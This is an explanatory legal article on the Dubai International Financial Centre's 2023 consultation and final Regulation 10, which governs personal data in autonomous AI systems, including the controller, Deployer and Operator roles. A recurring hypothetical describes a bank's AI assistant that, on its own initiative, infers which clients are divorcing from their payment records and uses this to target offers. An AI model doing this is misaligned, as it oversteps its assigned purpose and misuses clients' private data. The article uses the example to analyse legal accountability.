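# The 2023 DIFC consultation on Regulation 10 and personal data in autonomous systems

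## The DIFC and its data protection law before 2023

Regulation 10 governs the use of personal data by artificial intelligence and other autonomous systems. It has applied since 1 September 2023 in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone in Dubai with its own civil and commercial laws. The DIFC Authority, which administers the zone, had published a rather different first draft for public comment that April. The final rule is about five pages long and relies on an older statute, the Data Protection Law, DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020 (the Law), for its basic vocabulary, its definition of risky processing and its penalties.

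### A separate jurisdiction inside Dubai

The DIFC had more than 2,500 active companies by July 2024, including banks, asset managers, insurers and financial technology firms, according to the DIFC Commissioner of Data Protection's *Overview of DIFC Data Protection Law and Regulations*. In 2004 the United Arab Emirates passed a federal law that exempts financial free zones from federal civil and commercial legislation and lets their own authorities legislate on most matters outside criminal law. According to the DFSA, the DIFC's financial services regulator, a federal decree created the zone the same year. Dubai's current law on the DIFC, from 2021, also exempts the zone from the emirate's legislation, except for rules on the environment, health, public safety and food control.

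A general privacy statute, federal or local, would therefore not ordinarily apply to a bank in the DIFC, so the zone has to write its own if it wants one. It enacted its first data protection law in September 2004, replaced it in 2007 with one closer to the EU's data protection directive of the time, and replaced that in 2020. When federal officials later drafted a national data protection law, they excluded the financial free zones, and the DIFC Authority supported the exclusion.

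The 2020 Law also had a commercial purpose. Moving personal data across borders is much easier once a foreign government has formally accepted that the destination protects it well enough, a status called adequacy. The DIFC Commissioner of Data Protection says the drafters wanted to support bids for adequacy recognition by the United Kingdom and the European Commission, among others. They therefore followed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) closely, in places almost word for word, and took some ideas from California's consumer privacy act.

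### The Authority, the Commissioner and the Courts

The DIFC Authority's Board of Directors proposes statutes for the zone and makes the rules under them. The Commissioner of Data Protection administers and enforces the Law. Under the DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (2022), the consolidated text in force when the consultation opened, the President of the DIFC consults the Board and then appoints the Commissioner for up to five years. The Commissioner can enter premises, demand records, order a firm to stop processing and impose fines. The Commissioner also drafts rules and guidance.

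Disputes go to the DIFC Courts, a common-law system with a Court of First Instance, a Court of Appeal and a Small Claims Tribunal. The Courts describe themselves as operating independently (DIFC Courts, 2025). Their judges review the Commissioner's orders, hear appeals and award compensation.

The Commissioner must act independently and take instructions from no one, but the office is close to the Authority. The Board submits the Commissioner's budget to the President and appoints the auditors. The DIFC's *Commissioner of Data Protection*, an undated web page, names Jacques Visser as Commissioner, while the consultation paper, the DIFC Authority's *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023), asked the public to send comments to Visser as the Authority's Chief Legal Officer. The two documents suggest, but do not prove, that Visser held both posts in spring 2023. If so, the person collecting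 comments on the draft would also enforce it.

### Laws, Regulations and guidance

A DIFC Law is a statute that only the Ruler of Dubai can make, after the Authority's Board proposes a draft and the President approves it. In the DIFC's *Enactment Notice* (2020), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum enacted the Data Protection Law on 21 May 2020, with effect from 1 July. Firms then had until 1 October to comply fully, according to Latham & Watkins' *New Data Protection Law in the DIFC* (2020). Only another Law can change a Law. One amended the Data Protection Law in 2022, and a second, in July 2025, gave individuals a new statutory right to sue a firm that breaks it. DLA Piper, in *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025), considered this right the most significant of that year's changes.

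The Authority's Board can make Regulations on any matter related to the application of the Law, after consulting the Commissioner and without the Ruler's signature. Under Article 53, the Commissioner publishes the draft with a summary and a statement of its purpose, and the Authority invites comments for at least thirty days, unless the Board chooses a different period. The Commissioner can skip publication and comment after concluding that delay would harm the DIFC or a data subject. Regulations bind firms just as the Law does. The Commissioner's guidance and the Board's standards and codes of practice are not binding, but a standard becomes compulsory if the Board writes it into the Regulations.

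The choice of instrument limited what the drafters could do in 2023. On ordinary principles of delegated legislation, a board that makes rules under a statute cannot rewrite it, so the Board could add to the Law's definitions or make rules around them, but could not change them. The DIFC's existing *Data Protection Regulations* (2020) contained nothing on AI. Their seven parts were all procedural, covering matters such as record-keeping, registration fees and the form of a fine notice.

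### What the 2020 Law asks of a firm

The Law covers any firm incorporated in the DIFC, wherever it processes data, and any other firm that processes data there as part of stable arrangements. A data subject is the identified or identifiable living person the data is about. A controller is any person or firm that, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing, and a processor is any person or firm that processes data on a controller's behalf. If a payroll company pays a bank's staff on the bank's instructions, the bank is the controller and the payroll company is the processor. Under Article 24(9), a processor that starts to determine purposes and means itself becomes a controller for that processing and takes on all of a controller's duties.

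Under the general principles in Article 9, processing must be lawful, fair, transparent and secure. The data must be accurate, and a firm may keep it in identifiable form only as long as it needs to. The firm must process data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes determined at the time of collection", and later uses must not be incompatible with those purposes. This requirement causes the most trouble for autonomous software. Controllers and processors must be able to demonstrate their compliance to the Commissioner.

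Under Article 14, a firm must build these principles into its processing from the design stage. By default, it may process only the data needed for each specific purpose, and it may not make that data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the data subject's intervention. This is "data protection by design and by default", a phrase from European law.

Articles 16 to 18 allow any firm to appoint a data protection officer. They require one at firms that carry out High Risk Processing Activities systematically or regularly, and at the zone's own public bodies, except the Courts when acting judicially. The officer must know the Law, report directly to senior management, have enough resources and act independently. The officer monitors compliance, advises staff and serves as the Commissioner's point of contact, and may take on other duties that create no conflict of interest.

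Article 29 sets out what a controller must tell people when it collects their data. Sub-paragraph (1)(h)(ix) applies where the controller intends to process the data in a way that will limit or block the person's rights to have it corrected or erased, or to object. The controller must then explain the expected impact clearly and satisfy itself that the person understands and acknowledges the restriction. The provision does not mention technology, but the DIFC Commissioner of Data Protection connects it with the type of technology in use, and the reason is in two later articles. If a controller collected the data directly from the person and gave an explicit and prominent warning, Article 33(4) excuses it from correcting or erasing the data where this is technically unfeasible, and Article 34(3) lets it continue despite an objection. This might apply to a shared ledger that nobody can edit,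 or a trained model from which nobody can remove a single customer's record. Article 33(4) does not cover erasure requests from people who have withdrawn consent, or erasure requests about unlawful processing.

Under Article 38, a data subject may object to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or "other seriously impactful" consequences, and may require a manual review. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where other legislation authorises it with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented, though in the contract and consent cases the controller must still make manual review possible. None of these exceptions applies to minors. The article covers a system's output and does not address how the system arrived at its purpose.

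The 2020 Law mentions artificial intelligence only once, in Article 22(4)(c). A controller whose legal basis for processing has ended must normally delete the data, anonymise it or otherwise secure it. The article exempts data in a set that someone has lawfully used to train or refine an artificial intelligence system, if this presents no risk to the data subject's rights and the controller has first carried out an impact assessment.

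### Complaints and fines

A person who believes a firm has broken the Law can complain to the Commissioner, alone or with others in the same position. The Commissioner may investigate or mediate, and may then issue a direction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. Either side can appeal to the Courts within thirty days, relying only on the material the Commissioner had. Separately, under Article 64, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the Law can apply to the Courts for compensation, including for non-financial harm.

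Fines for particular breaches have ceilings. These were the maximums in force at the time of the consultation for the duties most relevant to Regulation 10:

| Article | Breach | Maximum fine (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | General principles | 50,000 |
| 14(3) | Data protection by design and by default | 25,000 |
| 16 | No data protection officer where one is compulsory | 50,000 |
| 20 | No impact assessment before high-risk processing | 20,000 |
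| 29 | Information owed to data subjects | 75,000 |
| 38 | Automated decisions | 100,000 |
| 59 | Disobeying a direction | 75,000 |

These are small sums for a large bank, but Article 62(3) also lets the Commissioner impose a general fine with no fixed ceiling, proportionate to the seriousness of the breach and the risk of harm. The fine for skipping an impact assessment looks oddly low beside the others. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* reports that the DIFC raised it to $50,000 in its July 2025 amendments.

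### High Risk Processing Activities

Processing counts as high-risk under Schedule 1 of the Law if it meets any one of four descriptions:

- **(a)** It includes "the adoption of new or different technologies or methods", and this either creates a materially increased risk to a data subject's security or rights or makes those rights harder to exercise.
- **(b)** It involves a considerable amount of personal data, staff data included, and is likely to result in a high risk to the data subject, for instance because the data is sensitive or poorly secured.
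- **(c)** It involves a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people's personal aspects, profiling included, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them.
- **(d)** It involves a material amount of special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion or criminal record.

A controller must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any of these, and must consult the Commissioner if the risks remain particularly high despite its safeguards. The definition is broad. Clifford Chance wrote in *Dubai International Financial Centre issues a new data protection* (2020) that it could arguably cover larger companies merely because they process a lot of employee data, and noted that the Commissioner's guidance referred to employers with large payrolls.

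The strictest part of the final Regulation 10 applies only to processing described in sub-clause (a), which sets two conditions. First, the processing must include the adoption of a technology or method that is new or different. Because "different" is enough, a technique that is decades old elsewhere could still qualify when a firm first switches to it. Second, there must be either a materially increased risk to people's security or rights, or greater difficulty for people in exercising their rights. The increase in risk is presumably measured against whatever the firm did before, though the Law names no baseline and no threshold. Greater difficulty in exercising rights is sufficient without any increase in risk. Volume of data, sensitivity and decisions about individuals, which are central to the other three descriptions, are not part of the test.

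The second effect overlaps with the notice under Article 29(1)(h)(ix). A firm that adopts a new AI tool and warns its customers that it will be unable to erase their data has nearly conceded in writing that sub-clause (a) applies. Neither the Law nor the Regulations states this connection, but such a firm would probably struggle to argue otherwise.

### When nobody determines the purpose

Most of these duties fall on the controller, which the Law defines as the person who determines the purposes and means of processing. Suppose a private bank in the DIFC licenses an AI assistant to answer clients' questions about their accounts. The bank chose that purpose and is plainly the controller. But suppose the assistant, under a broad instruction to keep clients satisfied, starts to infer from payment records which clients are getting divorced and uses this to decide what to offer them. Nobody at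 the bank or the vendor chose this. In a sense the assistant did, but a controller has to be a "person", which in the Law means a human being, a company or association, or a government.

The bank is still the obvious candidate for controller. It decided to run the assistant, gave the instruction and profits from the result, and a court might well find that enough. But the definition depends on who determines the purpose, not who benefits, so the bank could argue that it is not the controller. Article 24(9) does not settle the matter, because it covers a processor that takes over the decision, and the vendor did not. If the new use had no controller, it would have no processor either, because a processor by definition acts for a controller, and it would be unclear which party a client should bring a complaint against. Even if the bank is the controller, Article 9 remains a problem, because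 nobody had determined this purpose when the bank collected the payment records.

The DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), which contain the final rule, refer in their guidance notes to "potential problems" in applying the traditional roles where no person, strictly speaking, controls the processing or determines its purposes. The regulations introduce two new roles, Deployer and Operator, to address these problems.

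Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, had spread quickly by early 2023, and the DIFC Authority wrote in its consultation paper that rules for developing such systems fairly were "of immediate concern". The DIFC's drafters would borrow from two existing drafts, the EU's proposed AI Act and measures on generative AI services from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

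## What the April 2023 consultation proposed and how people responded

The DIFC Authority published its proposals on 18 April 2023 as Consultation Paper No. 2 of 2023 and accepted comments until 17 May. The DIFC's announcement, carried by Mondo Visione as *DIFC Announces Amended Data Protection Regulations For Consultation* (2023), gave the period as thirty days, the ordinary minimum under the Law. The DIFC's Director of Data Protection also announced the consultation on LinkedIn, according to *DIFC*, a subscriber notice from the privacy-law service DataGuidance. Lori Baker, who held that post in 2024, drove the drafting of the AI rule, according to *Lori Baker, CIPP/E, CIPT, FIP*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

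The paper is seven pages long and came with a full draft of the amended Regulations. The Authority asked the public fourteen questions: six about AI, five about personal data found by accident, and three about digital marketing. It wanted to hear from data protection officers, technology developers, marketing staff, lawyers, and landlords of DIFC offices, because former tenants sometimes leave files behind.

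Jacques Visser, who collected the comments as Chief Legal Officer, was almost certainly also the Commissioner at the time. The Legal 500's *Jacques Visser* (2017) lists Visser in both posts. Visser was Commissioner in October 2020, when the zone joined an international assembly of privacy regulators, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC becomes region first fully accredited member of Global Privacy Assembly*, and again in September 2023, according to a press release from the DIFC (2023). No source from the thirty-day consultation period gives Visser both titles, so a gap is possible but unlikely. A firm with doubts about its own compliance therefore had some reason to word its comments carefully. It could leave its name out, since the Authority made it optional for people to identify the organisation they represented.

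### The case for acting early

The Authority proposed to regulate AI systems while admitting that nobody understood them well. It wrote that they process "exponentially more" personal data than any earlier technology, but gave no figures. Newer, generative systems use instructions and patterns to learn how to process data. The Authority thought the technology could improve people's lives, but could also lead to bias, political or financial trouble, and actions that harm the people the data describes.

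The Authority said autonomous systems were still "a vastly unknown quantity", but held that the ways to direct their processing and reduce its risks were already familiar, because they were the ordinary duties of controllers and processors. It contrasted this approach with that of jurisdictions trying to regulate the content of algorithms, and called its proposal a small but important first step. Guidance with use cases and case studies would come next, and further regulation would develop from that guidance.

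This reasoning suits some duties much better than others. A firm can keep a list of its AI tools, or tell customers about them, without knowing how a neural network arrives at an answer. But the draft also required firms to show that a system is unbiased and to explain the processing in plain terms, which they cannot do without knowing a good deal about how the system works.

### The questions about AI

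The Authority asked whether data protection principles were a reasonable starting point for "regulating" AI systems (Question 9, quotation marks in the original), whether the approach would reduce the risk of harm to individuals (Question 10), and whether it would help designers build in controls while leaving them room to innovate (Question 11). For each question, it requested detailed reasons only from people who answered no.

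The remaining questions were more open. Question 12 asked for other approaches. Question 13 asked whether there should be a common set of international principles, and which governmental or non-governmental body would be best placed to agree them. Question 14 asked what else the Regulations or the guidance should address.

None of these questions concerned the wording of the draft, whereas in Questions 4 and 5, on found data, the Authority cited two numbered provisions and asked whether they were fair, necessary and proportionate. Respondents could criticise the definition of AI, or the clause that decided who would be accountable for an AI system, only under Question 14 or unprompted. The Authority did not mention the accountability clause in its explanatory text, although it would probably have changed the law more than all the rest of draft Regulation 10.

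### Which software and which duties

Draft Regulation 10 covered personal data processed "for use in, or to enable learning processes of, digital enablement technology", so it applied to training a model as well as using one. The draft did not define digital enablement technology, but it gave examples, "artificial intelligence and autonomous and automated systems", and called all such technology "Systems".

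The word "automated" is a problem because, read literally, it made the rule cover a large part of ordinary business software. Payroll programs and spam filters, for example, are automated and process personal data. In the consultation paper, the Authority had generative and machine-learning systems in mind, but a court would start with the words of the regulation.

The first duty was for controllers, processors and their subcontractors to follow the general principles in Article 9 of the Law if they directed, operated or supervised a System or used its output in any way. This mostly restated what the Law already required of them. The next provision introduced the new duties, which applied to anyone responsible for "an application or website service" that used a System to process personal data.

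The first of these was a notice. On first use or access, users had to receive a clear and explicit warning that the System might process personal data further in ways that no human had started or directed. The notice also had to indicate how the System would affect people's rights, with a reference to Article 29(1)(h)(ix), and to describe four things in plain terms:

- the purposes for which the System processes personal data
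- its output, and how that output is used
- the principles behind its design, with any built-in safeguards
- the codes, certifications or principles it complies with

For the last item, the drafters gave examples from the Dubai Digital Authority, the OECD, UNESCO and four financial regulators in the UAE, and allowed the Commissioner to add others. A firm had to list the codes it followed but did not have to adopt any of them.

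The bank whose AI assistant starts, unprompted, to look for clients who are getting divorced could not have listed this purpose in the notice, because it did not know about it. The general warning would have told a client only that something unplanned might happen. The warning was also for "users", so if only the bank's own staff used the assistant, it is not clear that clients would have received a notice under this provision.

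### Evidence on request

Firms also had to give outsiders certain evidence on request. An "affected party" could ask for evidence that a System met any audit or certification requirements the Commissioner had set, and for evidence of any algorithm that instructs the System to seek human intervention where its access to information might result in unjust bias. A "relevant party" could ask for the same kind of evidence about access by government authorities, including the police. The drafters did not define either term.

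The idea seems to have been that software should detect a risky case and stop so that a person can step in. For example, a lending tool might send an application to a loan officer when a check shows that the applicant's address is acting as a proxy for ethnicity. The Authority explained that a person should step in when a query might lead to the disclosure of personal data to government authorities, which Article 28 of the Law governs.

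The wording did not quite achieve this. Read literally, it required the algorithm itself to include a risk and impact assessment, which is normally a document that people write. It also did not directly require a firm to build such an algorithm. On bias, the firm had to provide evidence of "any" algorithm of this kind, so a firm with none could perhaps have answered that it had nothing to show. On government access, it had to provide evidence of "an algorithm or algorithms", which is harder to avoid.

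Finally, a relevant party could ask for a register. It had to list how the firm used its Systems, how data subjects could access the information in them, and which third parties or authorities regularly processed the data, with their locations if the firm knew them. The Commissioner could add to the list. Because "relevant party" was undefined, it is unclear whether a journalist or a competitor could have demanded a copy.

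### Design concepts and certification

The second half of the draft set out five "concepts" for the design of any System that might affect a data subject "negatively or positively", a condition that excludes very little:

- Fairness: Systems should treat everyone equally, regardless of race, gender or "other specifically subjective factors", and their designers should avoid biases that could lead to unfair outcomes.
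- Ethical: a System's decisions must be unbiased, and so must its data lineage, meaning the history of where its data came from and what happened to it.
- Transparent: data subjects and others must be able to get an explanation of the processing in non-technical terms, with supporting evidence.
- Secure: a System must keep personal data confidential and prevent breaches that could cause harm, including psychological and reputational harm.
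- Accountability: somebody must be answerable for the System and its outcomes, through mechanisms such as internal controls or regular outside audits.

Some of these requirements are impossible to meet as written. Hardly any large set of data about people is unbiased in every sense, and the drafters did not say how much bias was acceptable. They also did not say who had to do the designing. A bank that licenses a finished product does not design it, and the company that built it may process no personal data in the DIFC and so fall outside the Law.

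The text shows signs of haste. The accountability concept refers to an outside organisation "auditing our processes regularly", which reads as though it was copied from a company policy. The provision on the register uses the term "Requesting Authorities", then changes it to "Regulatory Authorities" one line later.

After the five concepts, the draft prohibited anyone from using a System to process personal data unless the System complied with all applicable audit and certification requirements that the Commissioner might establish. The draft contained no such requirements, so the prohibition would have had no effect at first. But the Commissioner could later have kept whole classes of software out of the DIFC by setting a standard that they failed. The draft did not limit this power to high-risk uses.

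### Making the beneficiary a controller

The last clause dealt with software that arrives at its own purposes. A person would count as the controller of a System's processing, "whether or not the person actually determines the purposes and means" (the test in the Law), if somebody else operated the System for that person's benefit, or if the person used the System's output or otherwise benefited from it.

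A processor had to meet three conditions together: it operated the System, it did so for somebody else's benefit, and it did not use or benefit from the output itself. (The provision on notices and registers relied on these definitions but cited them by the wrong number, 10.2.2 instead of 10.2.3.)

Under this approach, a client of the bank would know where to send a complaint. The bank is the controller because it benefits from the assistant's output, even though nobody chose to look for divorces. If the vendor runs the assistant for the bank and takes nothing from the output, it is a processor. If the vendor keeps the assistant's answers and trains its next product on them, it is using the output and becomes a controller too.

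The problem with the clause is that it would have applied to many other people. Suppose an insurer in the DIFC buys a report on a claimant from an investigation agency, which compiled it with an AI tool the agency chose. Any data protection law would make the insurer responsible for what it does with the report. The draft would also have made it a controller of the processing done by the agency's tool, which it had never seen and could not inspect. The insurer would presumably have had to provide the notices, the evidence and the register as well. Individuals who ask a chatbot a question also benefit from its output, but the Regulations apply only to persons whom the Law covers, which probably excludes most of them.

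The clause was also open to legal challenge. It applied for the purposes of "Regulation 10 and the Law", so it would in effect have rewritten the Law's definition of a controller, which the Authority's Board cannot do by regulation. The Authority could have replied that the statutory definition does not provide for software that sets its own purposes, and that the clause only filled this gap. That answer is fair in the bank's case but much weaker in the insurer's, where the agency plainly determined the purposes and means and there was already a controller to hold responsible under the Law.

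### Found data and marketing

The rest of the consultation was more routine, though draft Regulation 8 raised a similar issue of responsibility. Question 1 was whether a landlord who finds a former tenant's client files in an empty office becomes a controller or a processor. The answer was more or less in the draft text already, which referred to the finder as "an inadvertent Controller or Processor".

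The finder had to try to trace the previous holder and ask them to remove the files by a set date. If the files clearly contained personal data, the finder also had to work out how sensitive it was and whether a breach might have occurred, and report any possible breach to the Commissioner without undue delay. If the previous holder could not be found or did not respond, the finder had to ask the Commissioner for directions. Using or disposing of the files "in any way" was a contravention, so a landlord who simply threw them out could have been fined. Questions 4 and 5 were about whether these last two rules were fair.

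Draft Regulation 9 dealt with marketing messages, cookies and the consent that companies collect through websites and apps. When a company collected people's data for these purposes, it had to tell them and let them refuse at that point. Privacy settings had to default to the minimum the service needed, with "colour-neutral" buttons that did not nudge people towards a choice. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes did not count as consent. A company could keep contacting existing customers about similar products if it had obtained their details directly during a sale or negotiations for one, and if it continued to let them opt out. The Authority hoped that alignment with international practice would also protect DIFC firms from enforcement by regulators elsewhere, and asked in Question 7 whether it would.

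### What is known of the responses

No submission, list of respondents or feedback statement appears to be public. The DIFC Authority had reserved the right to publish any comment unless its sender objected, but it seems not to have done so. On *Consultation Papers*, its standing web page about the process, the Authority promises to "endeavor to take all comments received into account", but not to publish or answer them. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on amendments to Personal Data Protection Regulations 2020*, an independent timeline, lists the opening, the closing date and the start of the new rules, but nothing about responses.

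The DIFC did not mention any comments when it announced the finished rules in September 2023. Baker did not mention any either in DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), an application for a prize from the same assembly of privacy regulators. Neither source shows whether the Authority received any. The entry form names the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the Future of Privacy Forum and the International Association of Privacy Professionals as members of a committee that later advised on the rule, but that is not evidence that they commented on the draft.

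The surviving commentary from those weeks was written by law firms for their clients. Baker McKenzie (2023) summarised the proposals on 5 May without taking a position on their merits, and offered help to anyone who wanted to respond. It noted that the Authority had promised only to consider "further refinements" before enactment, and concluded that the Authority clearly intended to go ahead.

Pinsent Masons' *DIFC data protection regulations set for AI update*, also written before the deadline, gives the view of Martin Hayward, a technology lawyer at the firm's Dubai office. He thought the proposals should prompt businesses to better understand how their AI systems work, particularly where a multinational group adopts one system worldwide. This matters in practice for the notice, because a Dubai branch that uses software its head office chose may not know what principles the developers followed.

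Hayward's colleague Ross McAlister compared the five concepts with the five principles that the British government was then proposing for AI, and found a close resemblance. Fairness, transparency, security and accountability appear in both. The fifth British principle was contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right, while the DIFC's fifth concept was "ethical". Britain planned to let existing regulators interpret its principles in their own sectors, whereas the DIFC would have written its concepts into a binding regulation.

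Another difference McAlister noted was that the DIFC's draft would have required businesses to show evidence of algorithms that instruct the AI system itself to call for a human, where one might have expected the data subject to make the request. Article 38 of the Law already let people make that request about certain automated decisions, and the draft would have kept that right. Having the system call for a human was attractive because people often do not know that software has treated them unfairly, so they never ask for a review. But it would have helped only where developers had anticipated the kind of bias in question and written a check for it.

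## How the text changed between April and September 2023

The final Regulation 10 keeps the outline of the April draft. Firms must still follow the Law's general principles, give users a notice, produce evidence on request and respect five design concepts, and a person who benefits from a System still counts as its controller. The final version rewrites almost everything within that outline. It defines its terms, relaxes several requirements that firms could not have met, and adds restrictions much tougher than any in the April draft.

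The final Regulations also include twelve guidance notes, printed as footnotes to Regulation 10. The notes are the best evidence of the drafters' reasons, but they explain only the final wording and do not mention the draft or any comment on it, so the reason for a particular change often has to be inferred. Their legal weight is uncertain because the Regulations' rules on interpretation do not refer to them.

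| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Digital enablement technology", including automated systems | Autonomous and semi-autonomous machine-based systems |
| Treated as controller | Anyone who benefits from the System's output, or for whose benefit somebody else runs it | Deployer: anyone with authority over the System, or who benefits from it or its output |
| Treated as processor | Anyone who runs the System for another and takes no benefit from the output | Operator: a Provider that runs or supervises the System on a Deployer's direction |
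| Purposes in the notice | The System's purposes | Human-defined purposes, and the limits within which the System may define others |
| Codes in the notice | Codes the System "complies with" | Codes on which its design or development rests |
| Bias in decisions | "must be unbiased" | "should be unbiased and mitigated" |
| Intellectual property | No provision | Firms may redact evidence, but not from the Commissioner |
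| Self-defined purposes | No limit | Only within human-defined principles and constraints |
| High-risk use | No special rule | Prohibited unless the firm meets four conditions |

### Which systems the final rule covers

The September text defines a System as any machine-based system that runs autonomously or semi-autonomously, can process personal data for purposes that people or the system itself define, and can generate output from that processing. The title changed from "Digital Enablement Technology Systems" to "Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems" to match.

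This mostly solves the draft's problem with ordinary business software. The DIFC explains in a guidance note that it did not intend to cover purely automated systems, which have no autonomy and which humans control deterministically, because the Law already has provisions on automated processing. Regulation 10 therefore does not cover a payroll program or a spam filter that blocks a fixed list of words, but it probably covers a spam filter that learns from the messages users mark as junk. Many credit-scoring models are harder to place, since they give the same answer for the same input but no human wrote the rule that produces it. The DIFC did not say how much autonomy makes a system "semi-autonomous".

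Under another note, running a System that resembles the appearance or behaviour of an identifiable person counts as processing that person's data, even if the likeness is accidental and the System handles no other personal data. The drafters reasoned that a System's program code is itself data. A bank whose video avatar happened to look like a real newsreader would owe that newsreader a controller's duties, perhaps without knowing that the newsreader exists. Nothing in the body of Regulation 10 matches this note, so a court might give it little weight.

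### Where the new definitions came from

The notes list three foreign sources: guidelines from the OECD, the draft EU AI Act, and China's draft measures on generative AI. The word "deployer" came from the EU draft and helps to date the DIFC's rewriting. The European Commission's original proposal called a person who uses an AI system under their own authority a "user". Two committees of the European Parliament changed this to "deployer" on 11 May 2023, according to A&O Shearman's *European Parliament committees adopt their vision on the AI Act proposal*, and the full Parliament adopted the change on 14 June.

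The DIFC's drafters therefore probably wrote the new roles after 11 May, when the consultation had six days left, though they could have seen an earlier version of the committees' text. The phrase "machine-based system" also appears in the Parliament's version, but the OECD had used it since 2019, so it does not help date the roles.

The Chinese source suggests a latest date for the redraft. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) translates a draft dated 11 April 2023, a week before the DIFC consultation opened. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 13 July, but the DIFC's notes still call the measures a draft. The drafters either wrote the notes before then or did not update the reference. The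 redraft most likely took place between mid-May and mid-July.

The DIFC borrowed the terms "deployer" and "operator" from the EU but changed their meanings. In the Parliament's text, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, whereas in the DIFC a party only has to benefit from a system to be its deployer. The EU draft uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives, but in the DIFC it is a single role close to that of a processor. A multinational that copies its EU contract terms into a DIFC contract could easily put a party in the wrong role.

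### Deployers, Operators and Providers

A Deployer is any person under whose authority, on whose direction or for whose benefit a System runs, or who receives the benefit of its operation or output. That person need not run the System or determine its purposes. A Provider develops a System, or has one developed, to make it available to Operators or Deployers. An Operator is a Provider that also runs or supervises the System for a Deployer and on its direction. Regulation 10.3.4 treats the Deployer as a controller and the Operator as a processor, which keeps the draft's deeming clause in a new form.

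The drafters justify this by comparing a System to an employee. Because a System works under a firm's authority and for its benefit, they argue, the firm should be liable for what the System does and should set limits for it, just as it trains staff to follow privacy policies. The comparison works well for the bank whose assistant starts looking for clients who are getting divorced. If a clerk had done this, the bank would have been responsible even if no manager had asked for it.

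The comparison with an employee works badly for an insurer that buys a report from an investigation agency and never sees the AI tool behind it, because the tool resembles an employee of the agency rather than of the insurer. The comparison depends on both authority and benefit, but the definition of Deployer requires only one of them, and the insurer benefits from the tool's output. The draft's widest problem therefore remains. Further amendments that the DIFC proposed in 2026 would not change how responsibility is divided between deployers and operators, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy Proposed Changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations*.

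The legal objection to the draft clause also applies to the new clause, because the new clause still has effect for the purposes of the Law as a whole. The drafters call the deeming provisions "essential" because of how the Law defines controllers and processors, which comes close to admitting that they were working around the Law.

A Provider that only sells a System has few direct duties, though the prohibitions in Regulations 10.3.2 and 10.3.3 apply to anyone the Law covers who offers one commercially. Deployers and Operators are responsible for the notice, the evidence and the register. The drafters assigned the duties this way because those firms deal with the public, and expected them to buy only from developers who promise compliance by contract. A large bank might obtain such a promise, but a ten-person fund manager probably has to accept the developer's standard terms.

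Some commentators describe the Operator more loosely than the text does. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) describes Operators as technical service providers that develop Systems on a deployer's instructions. *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, by the compliance consultancy Waystone, treats any third-party vendor that supplies a System as the operator. Under the text, an Operator has to run or supervise the System, so a vendor whose software the bank runs on its own servers, without the vendor's supervision, is only a Provider.

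### One bank under both texts

Suppose the bank's assistant runs on the vendor's servers and answers clients' questions on the bank's instructions. The vendor also keeps the answers and uses them to train its next model.

Under the April draft, the bank and the vendor would both have been controllers, and the vendor's use of the output would also have disqualified it from being a processor. The draft applied these roles to the processing that generated the output, so the vendor would probably have been a joint controller even when answering the bank's clients, and would have owed those clients a controller's duties.

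Under the final text, the bank is a Deployer. The vendor is an Operator, because the final text drops the condition that an Operator take no benefit from the output. But the vendor learns from the output, which is surely a benefit, so it also fits the definition of a Deployer. Read literally, Regulation 10.3.4 makes the vendor both a controller and a processor for the same processing, and it does not specify which role prevails.

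The sensible solution is to treat the vendor as a processor when it answers clients and as a controller when it trains its model. Article 24(9) of the Law supports this, since a processor that determines its own purpose becomes a controller for that processing. In its *Previously asked questions*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, likewise treats an AI supplier as a processor when it follows instructions, but as a controller or joint controller when it uses personal data to build another model. British guidance does not bind the DIFC, though both laws are based on a European model of data protection law.

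The definition of Deployer also covers anyone who receives the benefit of a System's "operation", and a vendor is paid for operating it. If a fee counted as a benefit, every commercial Operator would also be a Deployer, and the distinction between the two would be pointless. A court would presumably read "benefit" more narrowly.

### A host that is not a Provider

If the bank downloads an openly available model and pays a cloud company to run it, the cloud company is not a Provider as the definition is worded, because it did not develop the model or have it developed. It is not an Operator either, because only a Provider can be one. Under the April draft, it would have been a processor because it ran the System for somebody else and did not use the output.

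This reading of the text is not settled, and the gap it leaves is smaller in practice than it seems. The cloud company still processes personal data for the bank, so it is an ordinary processor under the Law. It avoids the extra duties of an Operator, such as the notice and the register, but the bank still owes those as Deployer. The prohibitions still apply to the cloud company because they cover any "person" who operates a System. If it retrained the model before offering it to customers, it would arguably have developed a System and become a Provider.

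This gap may be unintentional. The drafters' note describes the Operator as "the technical service provider" acting on a Deployer's instructions, a description that fits the cloud company.

### The notice, the evidence and the register

The notice now separates purposes that people define from those a System defines for itself. For the second kind, the firm must describe all the human-defined principles and limits within which the System can choose new purposes. This fixes a flaw in the draft, which would have required the bank to list purposes it could not foresee. The bank can describe limits in advance, for example that the assistant may use payment records only to answer a client's own question.

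The notes make this duty much more demanding. They describe human-defined purposes as "hard coded", so that the System cannot change them. For any purpose a System generates, they call for an "exhaustive set of detailed principles" behind it. These descriptions fit traditional software better than a language model, whose aims come from training and from written instructions that it may not follow reliably.

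According to the notes, another aim is to inform people whom AI may affect, so that they can object or withdraw consent. But the regulation still requires the warning only for "users", who may not include the bank's clients.

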